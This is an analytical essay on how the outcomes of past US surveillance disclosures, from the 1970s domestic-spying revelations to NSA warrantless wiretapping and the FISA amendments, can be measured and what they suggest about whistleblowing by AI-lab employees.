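# What national-security disclosures predict about AI lab whistleblowing

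## How the effects of a disclosure can be measured

Since the early 1970s, US government employees and contractors have several times told journalists or legislators about secret surveillance programmes. Since 2024, employees of AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to speak publicly about dangers they see in their employers' work. People who want to predict what the newer disclosures will achieve often look to the older ones. Whether the older ones support any forecast depends first on how anyone can tell that a disclosure had an effect.

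The surveillance cases make a useful record because most are old enough that legislatures have voted, courts have ruled and judges have passed sentence. The public would also plausibly have learned little without an insider. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* lists secrets that reached Americans this way, including the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and the bulk collection of telephone records. Thoelecke (2026), in *The Public Interest Defense*, uses the political fallout from Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures to illustrate how whistleblowing can correct a government. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* extends the comparison to AI and argues that outsiders could probably learn only from insiders whether developers keep to their voluntary safety standards. But all three works argue for valuing or protecting people who speak out, so they naturally use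 disclosures that readers would recognise.

One agency and two laws come up throughout that record. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Defense Department, intercepts and analyses foreign communications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires the government to get approval from a special court, which sits in secret, before it carries out some kinds of intelligence surveillance. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national-defence information to people not entitled to it, and Thoelecke points out that the discloser's motive is irrelevant under the law. The American Constitution Society (ACS, 2017) calls it the main law that officials use against unauthorised disclosures. They used it sparingly for most of its history. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in 96 years, eight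 of them under President Obama.

### Terms and recipients

A disclosure is an insider's release of non-public information, or of a warning based on it, to someone outside the usual chain of command. A documentary disclosure includes internal records that outsiders can check, while a warning is an insider's public statement of concern, made without releasing such records. The difference matters for measurement because a judge or legislator can act on an authentic document without trusting the person who supplied it, but a warning depends much more on the speaker's credibility.

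A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to the press, usually by someone who stays anonymous. But Pozen argues that much of what Americans call leaking falls somewhere between authorised and unauthorised, and coins the word "pleak" for it. A "plant" is a release that senior officials want.

"Whistleblower" is harder to define. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, reserves the word for lawful reporting. Its *What Is Whistleblowing?* defines a whistleblower as someone who takes information to an authorised recipient in the reasonable belief that it shows wrongdoing. Near and Miceli's much-cited academic definition from 1985, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, is broader. It covers current or former members who reveal "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to anyone who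 may be able to act. Someone who gives classified documents to a newspaper can be a whistleblower under the academic definition but a lawbreaker under ODNI's. Journalists also use the word loosely. The headline of *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, applied it to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Companies sometimes reply that the person is merely a disgruntled employee, according to Transformer. "Discloser" fits all of these people and implies no judgement of them.

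Recipients differ in how much they can do about a report and how much of a record they leave. A manager can often fix a problem fastest, but a report to one's own manager is not yet a disclosure because it stays within the chain of command. An inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside a government agency, is further removed from the person reporting, as is a regulator that oversees a private company. ODNI counts supervisors and inspectors general among its authorised recipients and excludes anyone outside government or without a security clearance.

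A 1998 law also lets US intelligence employees take a complaint to Congress, but only if it is an "urgent concern." ODNI's *What Should I Report?* defines this as a serious problem or violation in an intelligence activity involving classified information, a false statement to Congress, or reprisal for reporting such a concern. Disagreement with public policy does not qualify.

Outside experts are harder to classify as recipients of a disclosure. Some AI developers let independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, examine their models or safety practices, so talking to outsiders is part of some employees' jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) describes a dispute at OpenAI over when such conversations go beyond the job and breach confidentiality.

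Whistleblower protections for US intelligence employees do not cover leaks to the media, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief*. At a private company, legal protection depends on what is reported as well as who receives the report, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains.

Insiders often try more than one recipient. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) compiled cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. They found that half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the final ones went outside. A single remembered case may therefore include several earlier reports that achieved nothing. Anyone who scores only the last report will overestimate how effective reporting is in general and learn little about the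 channels that failed.

### What counts as an effect

It makes sense to score a disclosure on four outcomes separately, since a disclosure can succeed on one and fail on another.

Legal effects are the easiest to check, because a statute or a court ruling has a date and a text. A hearing or a bill that never passes is a weaker result, since it shows only attention. After an exposure, a legislature may restrict a secret programme or pass a law that gives it the legal footing it lacked, so a tally of new legislation that doesn't record the direction of each law will mix up opposite results. Evidence that the disclosure contributed would include a judgment that relies on the released documents, or a plaintiff who could sue only because of them.

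An agency or company can change its rules after a disclosure and carry on much as before, so its conduct has to be measured separately. The strongest evidence of changed conduct is that a programme ended, that someone outside the agency or company confirmed it, and that no equivalent programme replaced it under another name or legal authority. A promise of reform is weak evidence until someone checks it. The results also depend heavily on what counts as an effect. AIWI, an organisation that advises insiders at AI companies, has published six case studies of named technology whistleblowers and reports that 100% of them had "company impact". That category includes increased public or regulatory scrutiny, as well as product changes and greater transparency. Scrutiny comes from outside a company, so the figure might well be lower if the test required a change in what the company itself did. AIWI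 credits only two of the six with new legislation.

A disclosure can lead companies that supplied data to the exposed organization, or that compete with it, to change their products, contracts or security. A technical change with a known date is good evidence of this effect, and the evidence is stronger if companies named in the disclosure changed sooner or more than similar companies that were not named.

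Measuring a shift in public attitudes requires, at minimum, asking comparable samples the same question before and after a disclosure. A single poll taken afterwards cannot show a shift, and two polls with different wording are hardly better. What people do can also differ from what they tell pollsters, so records of behaviour are a useful supplement.

For anything that researchers can count over time, a comparison group helps a great deal. Take an invented example. Visits to web pages on sensitive subjects fall from 1,000 a day to 800 after a disclosure about surveillance, while visits to similar pages on harmless subjects fall from 1,000 to 950. The simple before-and-after drop is 200. The harmless pages suggest that 50 of those visits would have gone anyway, perhaps because of the season, which leaves an estimated effect of 150:

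(800 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −150

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that traffic to the two groups of pages would have moved in parallel without the disclosure. Nobody can fully test this assumption. If the disclosure also frightened people away from the harmless pages, the method understates the effect.

Harm to the discloser, such as dismissal, prosecution or loss of pay, should be measured separately, because how the discloser fared does not show whether the disclosure caused reform. This harm matters because it affects how many other insiders will come forward, but it is also uncertain. Beri and Baker put the share of their whistleblowers who suffered retaliation at 57–67%, a range because they could not settle the question in three of the 30 cases. Even when a discloser was clearly dismissed, the employer might have done the same without the disclosure.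 Under US intelligence law, an agency can defend a personnel decision by showing that it would have made the same decision without the protected disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

That legal test is an example of a general problem. The effect of a disclosure is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Without the disclosure, a reporter might have found the story another way a year later, or the agency might have dropped the programme because it was expensive and produced little.

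AIWI's work shows how easy it is to claim more influence than the evidence supports. In its announcement of the case studies, AIWI credits the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, with influencing several pieces of legislation, including California's AI law SB 53. Further down the same page, it describes the direct link between the case and policy as unknown. The later wording is safer, because a law that addresses a discloser's complaint is consistent with influence but would look the same if legislators had already been worried.

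Secrecy makes the counterfactual even harder to establish in intelligence cases. Pozen wrote in 2013 that the literature reflected "only a rudimentary understanding" of what leaks bring about, inside government or outside it, and argued that tolerating leaks has on the whole served the executive branch. Replying in *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) doubted that anyone could judge the overall consequences of such tolerance, partly because secrecy often prevents a full account of the harm that leaks cause. Sagar thought observers could at most become clearer about whether particular results are tolerable. This objection applies most strongly to attempts to add up benefits and harms. It applies less to narrower questions, such as whether a released document led to a particular court ruling, since much of the evidence for that is public.

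Even where the records are open, several causes usually act at once. A disclosure may come in the same year as an election, a lawsuit or a terrorist attack. If a surveillance law has a sunset clause, it lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so legislators have to vote on it whether or not an insider has spoken. The disclosure may then have changed the content of the new law without causing the vote.

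A subtler problem is confounding, where a third factor makes both the disclosure and the reform more likely. Widespread distrust of government, for instance, could embolden insiders to speak and legislators to act, so the two would occur together even if the disclosure had no effect. Officials may also plant a secret because they have already decided to change a policy, in which case the disclosure comes before the change but doesn't cause it.

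The remaining obstacle, selection bias, is probably the most serious one for forecasting from the surveillance record. People remember famous disclosures, and a disclosure is more likely to become famous if it had an effect. The following numbers are invented to show how far this can mislead.

| Invented example | Disclosures | Reform followed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Became famous | 10 | 6 | 60% |
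| Did not become famous | 90 | 2 | about 2% |
| All | 100 | 8 | 8% |

Someone who studies only the famous cases will conclude that disclosure leads to reform more often than not. The 60% is correct for famous disclosures, but an insider deciding whether to speak cannot know whether theirs will become famous, so 8% is the better starting estimate for them. The table also does not prove that fame brings reform, because in some of the six cases the reform may have come first and made the disclosure famous. If three of the eight reforms would have happened without disclosure, then disclosure caused five, and the rate falls to 5%.

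Real collections of cases have this weakness. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that their sample includes only successful disclosures and leans towards famous ones. AIWI started with more than 70 cases and selected by subject rather than result, but it could only choose cases that were public. Named people also account for a shrinking share of disclosures. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* found 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety in the year to February 2026, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

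Finance offers a rough example of a fuller count, because a regulator logs all the tips it receives, including those that never become public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. That is about one award for every 530 tips, but it is not a success rate, since many tips come from outsiders, an award may relate to a tip from an earlier year, and a tip can be useful without earning an award. Still, a list of well-known financial whistleblowers would not show how many tips the regulator received.

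Selection can also hide successful internal reports. When an employee tells a manager about a fault and the manager fixes it, journalists usually don't write about it and researchers don't collect it as a case. Transformer, whose writer reported on the Snowden documents for the Guardian, observes that whistleblowers usually approach the media only after official channels have failed them. If that holds generally, the public record underrepresents internal reports that made a disclosure unnecessary, relative to disclosures that changed the law.

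## The exposure of domestic spying in the 1970s

In the first half of the 1970s, Americans learned that the Army, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had been spying on people inside the United States. The fullest account comes from the Church Committee, which investigated the agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976 under Senator Frank Church. Its *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that the agencies had investigated many people they did not suspect of any crime. Only part of this exposure began with disclosures by insiders.

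### The Army and the FBI

Christopher Pyle was an Army captain who taught at the Army's intelligence school. While touring an Army facility, he noticed a stack of computer punch cards about ordinary citizens, most of whom had done nothing more subversive than attend a campus talk or church meeting, according to Common Dreams (2020). Pyle left the Army in July 1968 and offered an article to the New York Times, which declined it. The Washington Monthly published it in January 1970, and 41 newspapers reprinted it.

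The Army's programme had begun in 1965 as preparation for riots. By 1970 it was collecting reports on clergymen, politicians and anti-war activists and sharing them with the FBI, the CIA and local police, as The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* describes. The Church Committee estimated that the Army's files included about 100,000 Americans.

Senior Army officials publicly denied Pyle's account. But legislators wrote to the Army with questions, and Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired a subcommittee on constitutional rights, held hearings in early 1971. By then other former soldiers had supported Pyle's account. According to the Congressional Record, one of them had served on the task force the Army set up to handle Congress's inquiries about the programme. Ervin's staff also studied the files, and the Senate Judiciary Committee published their analysis, which concluded that the monitoring had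 no practical value to commanders.

The Army first tried to cut the programme in June 1970, after the press reports led two congressional committees to schedule hearings. The Defense Department imposed its own controls in March 1971, a few months after NBC News reported that the Army had been watching a senator and a congressman.

Pyle's article also led a group of activists to sue the Army, and their complaint cited the Washington Monthly as the source of its facts. The trial judge dismissed the case. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970), the judge saw no difference between the Army's files and a newspaper's. An appeals court revived the suit, but the Supreme Court ended it by a five-to-four vote in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972).

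The majority held that the activists lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they could not show that the Army had directly injured them or was about to. The activists had argued that the mere existence of the files discouraged people from speaking freely. The majority thought this "chilling" effect was not enough, and that continuous monitoring of the executive was a job for Congress. Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that no law authorised the Army to watch civilians.

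One of the five justices in the majority, William Rehnquist, had defended the executive's surveillance powers before Ervin's subcommittee as a Justice Department official, and he refused to withdraw from the case. Without his vote, the Court would have tied and the appeals court's ruling would have stood. *Laird* became a lasting obstacle to surveillance lawsuits, because people can rarely prove that a secret programme has targeted them.

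On 8 March 1971, eight anti-war activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took about 1,000 documents. None of them worked for the FBI, so the case is evidence about the effects of disclosed documents, not about insiders. The burglars mailed copies anonymously to journalists and members of Congress. Most of the recipients, including the New York Times and Senator George McGovern, handed their copies to the FBI, according to WHYY's *Remembering the 1971 raid on the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania*. The Washington Post published a front-page story by Betty Medsger on 24 March. The first document she read encouraged agents to interview more dissenters, according to SF State Magazine's *Inside Hoover's FBI*. About 200 agents looked for the burglars but never found them, according to CJR (2014).

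One of the stolen documents contained an unexplained word, COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program." This was the FBI's name for its efforts, begun in 1956, to disrupt groups it considered dangerous, from the Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan to civil rights organisations. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counted 2,370 approved actions. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery, spread false claims that group members were police informers, and contacted employers to get people fired.

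The FBI ended COINTELPRO on 27 April 1971, seven weeks after the burglary. Officials wrote that they were doing so "for security reasons," and they allowed for similar actions in exceptional circumstances. The FBI at first told the Church Committee that it could find no such actions, but the committee later established that there had been at least three.

Outsiders did not learn what the word meant until much later. According to Today in Civil Liberties History, Carl Stern, a television reporter, requested documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained the first ones in December 1973. The Justice Department did not investigate until 1974, and even then it agreed to work from summaries the FBI had prepared.

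### The CIA and the NSA

The 1947 law that created the CIA gives it no internal-security role. On 22 December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the agency had nevertheless kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. His story, *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces*, relied on unnamed government sources and called the operation "massive." Colby, the agency's director, disputed that word but not the whole story. In *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Colby to President Ford*, he conceded that the CIA had "made certain errors."

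The CIA had curtailed the operation, called CHAOS, before Hersh wrote about it. In May 1973 James Schlesinger, then the agency's director, discovered that nobody had fully briefed him on its dealings with E. Howard Hunt. Hunt was a White House operative whose part in another burglary had just come out at Daniel Ellsberg's trial for leaking the Pentagon Papers. Schlesinger ordered employees to report anything else that looked questionable. Their answers filled 694 pages, which people at the CIA called the "family jewels." The agency then ended or limited several programmes, including CHAOS.

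Hersh's report led to investigations of the agencies. President Ford set up the Rockefeller Commission on 4 January 1975 to examine the CIA's domestic activities. The Senate created the Church Committee on 27 January, and the House formed its own committee.

The NSA was harder to investigate because no journalist had yet exposed it. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider, one of the two Church Committee staff members assigned to the job, describes their early attempts. Retired NSA employees were willing to talk, but the worst abuses they could name were the allocation of parking spaces and some false timesheets. The agency kept its operations so separate that most employees knew nothing about the important ones.

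The breakthrough came in May 1975, when the committee received a copy of the family jewels. They mentioned the NSA twice, once in connection with a New York office where the agency copied telegrams. The NSA gave the committee little more information until August, when the New York Times published an allegation apparently leaked by the committee's own staff. The agency then wanted to explain itself and sent someone to brief Snider.

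The office was part of an operation called SHAMROCK. Three telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since August 1945, although their lawyers had advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. In later years NSA analysts read about 150,000 messages a month, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. They mainly wanted foreign governments' messages, but the agency also kept a "watch list" of Americans, many of them active in the anti-war and civil rights movements, and could search the telegrams for their names.

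Ford telephoned committee members to ask them not to publish, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to them in person. They voted, largely along party lines, to publish anyway and to name the companies. The resolution that created the committee allowed it to release classified information by majority vote, an authority that no individual NSA employee had.

### What stopped the programmes

The Church Committee concluded that "public airing" had been the most effective way to end or reform improper operations, but its own evidence is more mixed. The table lists the main reasons the committee recorded for why operations ended or were reformed.

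| Programme | Ended or cut back | Main reasons recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army files on civilians | From June 1970 | Press reports and planned hearings |
| COINTELPRO (FBI) | April 1971 | Press reports based on the stolen files |
| New York mail opening (CIA) | 1973 | Officials thought it illegal and too risky after Watergate |
| CHAOS (CIA) | After May 1973 | The family jewels inventory |
| Watch list (NSA) | Autumn 1973 | Doubts about its legality, and a court case that threatened to reveal it |
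| SHAMROCK (NSA) | May 1975 | Little intelligence value, and a greater risk of exposure |

Only the Army programme and COINTELPRO ended after the public had heard about them. Officials ended the other four in secret, often partly because they feared exposure. CIA officials called this risk "flap potential" and weighed it against the value of an operation.

Fear of exposure did not always stop domestic spying. In the 1960s, while a Senate subcommittee was investigating government snooping, the CIA considered suspending its mail opening. It continued after the chief postal inspector said that the inquiry would "soon cool off." Officials seem to have taken the threat of exposure most seriously when they expected someone to follow it up.

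SHAMROCK is a weak example of disclosure forcing an agency to give up a program it wanted. Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, ended it three months before the leak to the New York Times, and officials believed that other methods of collection could largely replace it. The disclosure may have had more effect on the NSA's later conduct. Snider, who was the CIA's inspector general when he wrote his account 23 years later, credits the investigation with making the NSA adopt and follow strict rules. He was well placed to know, but he was judging his own investigation, and he wrote before the warrantless wiretapping that began in 2001.

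### From exposure to law

Hersh accused the CIA in his article, but he had no power to compel testimony. The Church Committee could issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath, and its staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents on COINTELPRO alone. By the time it published its final report in April 1976, legislators could rely on documents and sworn testimony instead of having to decide whether to believe an anonymous source.

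The first new limits were internal Justice Department guidelines, which Levi issued in March 1976. They allowed the FBI to open a full domestic security investigation only if specific facts suggested that a person or group was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general approve "preventive action" against expected violence, but the department dropped that provision. Because the guidelines were not laws, a later attorney general could loosen them without asking Congress, as William French Smith did in 1983.

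Congress also set up permanent intelligence committees to oversee the agencies, first in the Senate in May 1976 and then in the House in July 1977. The Senate had rejected a similar proposal in 1966 by 61 to 28.

FISA took longer. Ford and a group of senators were working on a wiretapping bill before the Church Committee finished. The committee welcomed the bill as a step in the right direction, but it lapsed. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a new version in 1977 with President Carter's support. The Senate passed it 95 to 1, and Carter signed it on 25 October 1978.

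Before FISA's special court can authorise a wiretap in the United States, the attorney general must approve the application and a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the target is an American, the judge cannot base that finding solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as joining a protest. The government must also follow rules that limit what it keeps and shares about Americans. Anyone who deliberately wiretaps outside the law commits a crime.

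That would have ruled out much of what the NSA did with its watch list, at least for people whose only known activity was protest. But the act did not restrict most interception abroad. Senators also tried to write full legal charters for the intelligence agencies, but gave up in 1980.

Some of this might have happened without the disclosures. Some of the pressure for a wiretapping law came from the Supreme Court, which ruled in the criminal case *Keith*, a week before *Laird*, that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds. The Court left open the rules for foreign powers and their agents, so Congress had a reason to legislate regardless of what the press reported. Watergate had also changed what officials thought they could get away with, and years of war in Vietnam had reduced the trust that once protected the agencies. In November 1974, three months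 after President Nixon resigned, Democrats gained 49 seats in the House.

Comparing Pyle's disclosure with Hersh's gives a rough idea of how much timing mattered. Pyle's disclosure in 1970 brought hearings and cutbacks, but Congress never passed Ervin's bill to ban military surveillance of civilians. The Privacy Act of 1974, which Ervin sponsored, did restrict the records that federal agencies could keep on people's political activities. Hersh's report brought a Senate investigation within five weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Hersh wrote for the front page of the New York Times and Pyle for a small magazine. Still, it suggests that in an unfavourable political climate, disclosure could stop a programme more easily than produce a major law. Without the disclosures of the 1970s, Congress might well have passed a wiretapping statute, but it would have known much less about what the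 statute needed to prevent.

People still disagree about how much FISA has limited surveillance. Critics see the court as a rubber stamp because its judges normally hear only the government's side, in secret, and rarely refuse a request. The government's annual reports show that the court refused about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012.

Defenders answer that the figures count only final applications. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the government often rewrites or withdraws a request after the court's staff or judges raise problems. The court found that 24.4% of the matters before it during three months of that year had changed substantively because of its questions or actions. This makes the 99.9% approval rate much less damning. But a substantive change could mean that the government supplied more information, not that it did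 less surveillance, and the court made its count that summer, when Edward Snowden's disclosures had put the court under unusual scrutiny.

Neither figure includes the requests that officials never made because they knew the law would not allow them, and preventing those requests may have been most of FISA's effect. The Bush administration's decision in 2001 to bypass the court is some evidence that the court's requirements constrained officials. It also showed that the court could do little about surveillance that nobody brought before it.

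## The NSA's warrantless wiretapping, 2001 to 2008

On 4 October 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA court under a programme code-named Stellar Wind. The agency started two days later, according to a New Yorker article by Jane Mayer (republished by Common Dreams, 2011). NSA analysts listened to international calls and read international emails when they believed that one party had links to al-Qaeda, even if the other was an American in the United States. The agency also collected records of who had phoned or emailed whom, including those of millions of people it did not suspect of anything. Bush renewed the authorisation roughly every 45 days, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the president's wartime powers as commander-in-chief allowed it.

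Some people who thought the wiretapping was illegal used authorised channels, and others went to the New York Times. Both groups objected to the same surveillance in the same few years, so this case allows a closer comparison of the two routes than most cases do. But the best-known internal complaint did not mention the wiretapping.

### Complaints inside the government

William Binney, a senior NSA mathematician, had led the development of ThinThread, a system that sorted digital communications as it collected them and encrypted Americans' messages until a court issued a warrant. In 2000 the agency's director, Michael Hayden, chose a rival system called Trailblazer, largely because NSA lawyers thought ThinThread would still intrude too much on Americans. After the September 11 attacks, colleagues told Binney that the agency was using parts of ThinThread on Americans with the privacy controls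 removed. Binney retired at the end of October 2001, and two colleagues, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, left around then.

Binney took the matter to Diane Roark, who oversaw the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee's Republican majority. From February 2002, Roark wrote memos urging the committee's leaders, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, to have the protections restored or the programme stopped. Pelosi's spokesman later denied that she had received any. In Frontline's *Diane Roark*, a 2013 interview, Roark says the leaders had already accepted the programme and promised not to discuss it with anyone, so they could not ask their own staff for advice. Roark also confronted Hayden. She tried to reach the FISA court's chief judge and Chief Justice William Rehnquist, but neither would meet her. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, raised the same concern with the agency's top lawyer and, by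 Drake's account, was told it was "none of your business."

In September 2002 Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer and neglected ThinThread. Drake, who still worked at the agency, did not sign the complaint but supplied documents. The four left out the wiretapping because, as Roark told Frontline, the inspector general answered to the Secretary of Defense and the White House backed the programme. At the end of a meeting with the investigators, Roark asked the others whether they wanted to raise "the other issue," and Binney shook his head.

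The audit took until December 2004 and largely supported the complaint. The auditors found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" and that its new system might be less capable, later and much more expensive than it needed to be, according to *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* by POGO, a watchdog group. But the auditors could only recommend changes, and the NSA rejected two of their six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). That report also notes that many interviewees asked the auditors not to identify them because they feared reprisal from management. The public first saw the report, heavily redacted, in 2011, after POGO requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

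It is still unclear whether ThinThread would have worked better. Hayden has maintained that it could not handle the volume and variety of modern communications. But a former congressional aide who had read the unredacted audit told McLaughlin that the documents vindicated ThinThread's supporters (*Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers*, 2017).

Mayer suggests that the inspector general's audit may only have hastened the end of Trailblazer, which the NSA abandoned in 2006 after spending $1.2 billion on it. Even that is hard to credit to the audit alone, because Drake had also become an anonymous source for the Baltimore Sun, which began publishing articles about the agency's failures in January 2006.

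One internal objection did change the surveillance. In March 2004 James Comey, the deputy attorney general, refused to certify that part of the programme was legal. He and several other officials, including the FBI director, prepared to resign. Bush then ordered changes, and that July the NSA resumed its bulk collection of email records under an order from the FISA court. Comey had much more leverage than Roark or Drake because the White House wanted the Justice Department's signature, and a wave of resignations in an election year would probably have exposed the programme.

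### The New York Times

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who prepared applications for the FISA court, noticed that 5% to 10% of cases went through a separate track. Only the attorney general could sign these applications, and only one judge could approve them. Tamm recalls in Frontline's *Thomas Tamm* that when he asked about this, a supervisor said she assumed it was illegal and did not want to ask questions. Tamm then asked an aide on the Senate Judiciary Committee whether Congress knew. She said she couldn't tell him, and warned that whistleblowers often don't end up well. In 2004 Tamm called Eric Lichtblau, a New York Times reporter, from a pay phone in a subway station.

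Tamm could describe the odd procedure but did not know what the NSA was collecting. Lichtblau's colleague James Risen had sources who knew. The eventual story drew on nearly a dozen current and former officials, so it might well have appeared without Tamm. *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle* (Isikoff, 2008) revealed Tamm's part three years later.

The reporters had a draft by autumn 2004. Hayden and other officials told the paper that publishing it would damage efforts to stop another attack. Bill Keller, the executive editor, decided against publication shortly before that November's presidential election, and the Washington bureau chief, Philip Taubman, turned down a reworked version in December.

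In The Intercept (2018), Risen gives several reasons why the paper changed its mind a year later. He had put the story in a book due out in January 2006, and one senior editor warned Keller that they "would look like idiots" if they were still holding it by then. The editors had also discovered that officials had misled them by claiming that the NSA did not read or listen to anything without a warrant. A new source then said that some officials feared prosecution. The paper published the story on 16 December 2005, after Lichtblau heard that the White House had considered asking a court to block publication. Keller has defended both holding the story and publishing it, arguing in part that the national mood had changed.

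The delay meant that Americans voted in 2004 without knowing about the programme. It also shows that the government can still influence a disclosure after it reaches the press, since officials can lobby an editor much as they can a congressional leader. According to The Intercept, Edward Snowden decided not to take his documents to the Times in 2013 because of the delay.

The story reported that the NSA was monitoring up to 500 people in the United States at any one time, according to the excerpt in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by James Risen and Eric Lichtblau*. Bush soon confirmed the wiretapping and called the leak "a shameful act." Senators forced a delay in a vote to renew the Patriot Act, and both parties promised investigations. The FBI's search for the sources later led agents to raid complainants' homes and prosecutors to charge Drake, although the Trailblazer critics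 had not been the Times's sources.

But Bush had confirmed only the wiretapping of people with suspected links to al-Qaeda. Roark, who knew about the bulk collection, thought the least controversial part of the programme had come out. USA Today reported in May 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given customers' phone records to the government, but the administration still did not acknowledge that part of the programme.

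### Mark Klein and AT&T

Mark Klein is the closest match in this history to an employee of an AI developer, because he worked for a private company and had no security clearance. From 2003 he ran a room in an AT&T building in San Francisco where the company's fibre-optic network joined the wider internet. Only employees with NSA clearances could enter Room 641A, on the floor below, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026). A splitter divided the light in the cables, sending one copy of the traffic to its destination and the other to Room 641A.

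Klein retired in 2004 and kept AT&T engineering documents that showed the wiring and listed equipment for the room. He had already written an account of what he found, but he did not take it to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, until January 2006, a month after the Times story.

Klein knew the wiring first-hand but had never operated the equipment in the secret room, so he had to infer what it did with the traffic and where the results went. J. Scott Marcus, a former internet adviser to the Federal Communications Commission, examined the evidence as an expert witness. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* summarises the testimony as showing that the equipment was well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data for surveillance.

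That made surveillance very plausible, but it did not show what the NSA kept. Klein's own statement, republished as CorpWatch's *US: AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, linked the room to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project that Congress had largely stopped funding in 2003. He seems to have been right about the cables but to have guessed which programme they served.

EFF filed a class action on behalf of AT&T's customers, *Hepting v. AT&T*, on 31 January 2006. FISA allowed each victim of unlawful surveillance to claim at least $1,000, so a class of one million customers could have claimed $1 billion under that law alone. AT&T considered Klein's documents confidential business information and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to make EFF return them. Walker refused but kept them under seal. The government asked him to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state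 secrets.

Walker let the case continue in July 2006. Unlike the activists in *Laird v. Tatum*, AT&T's customers could claim a direct injury, since they alleged that the company was copying everyone's traffic, including theirs. In a parallel suit, the American Civil Liberties Union persuaded another judge that the wiretapping was unconstitutional, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications.

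Klein's evidence helped EFF make a specific allegation. But when Walker considered whether AT&T's cooperation was still a secret, he looked only at what the government and the phone companies had said publicly. Bush's admission, which the Times story had forced, may therefore have done more than Klein's documents to prevent the case from being dismissed.

### The laws of 2007 and 2008

In January 2007, two months after Democrats won control of Congress, the administration announced that the FISA court had approved the wiretapping and that Bush would not renew his own authorisation. That spring another judge on the court took a narrower view of what FISA permitted, and the administration asked Congress to change the law.

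The Protect America Act, which Bush signed on 5 August 2007, removed the need for individual court orders when the target was reasonably believed to be abroad, even if the NSA collected the communications inside the United States. The FISA court could review only the government's procedures for deciding that targets were abroad. The act was written to expire after about six months, and it lapsed in February 2008 while the House and Senate argued over whether to protect the phone companies from lawsuits.

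The FISA Amendments Act, signed on 10 July 2008, gave the companies their protection and the government a longer-lasting power, Section 702. Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence give the court the categories of foreign intelligence they want to collect, with rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' information. If the court approves, the NSA picks the individual targets itself, and US companies must help. The NSA may not target Americans or anyone inside the United States, but it can collect the messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets.

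| | FISA (1978) | Secret wiretapping (2001–2007) | Section 702 (2008) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | A judge, for each target | The president, for the whole programme | A judge, for yearly categories and rules |
| Who can be a target | Foreign powers and their agents, including some Americans | Suspected al-Qaeda associates, in the US or abroad | Foreigners abroad |
| Permitted purpose | Foreign intelligence | Counterterrorism | Foreign intelligence |
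| Legal basis | Public law | Secret presidential order | Public law |

The act also required judges to dismiss a lawsuit against a company if the attorney general certified that the government had assured the company in writing that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. The certification had to be supported by substantial evidence, but the assurance did not have to be correct. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld most of that decision in 2011. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012, and no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

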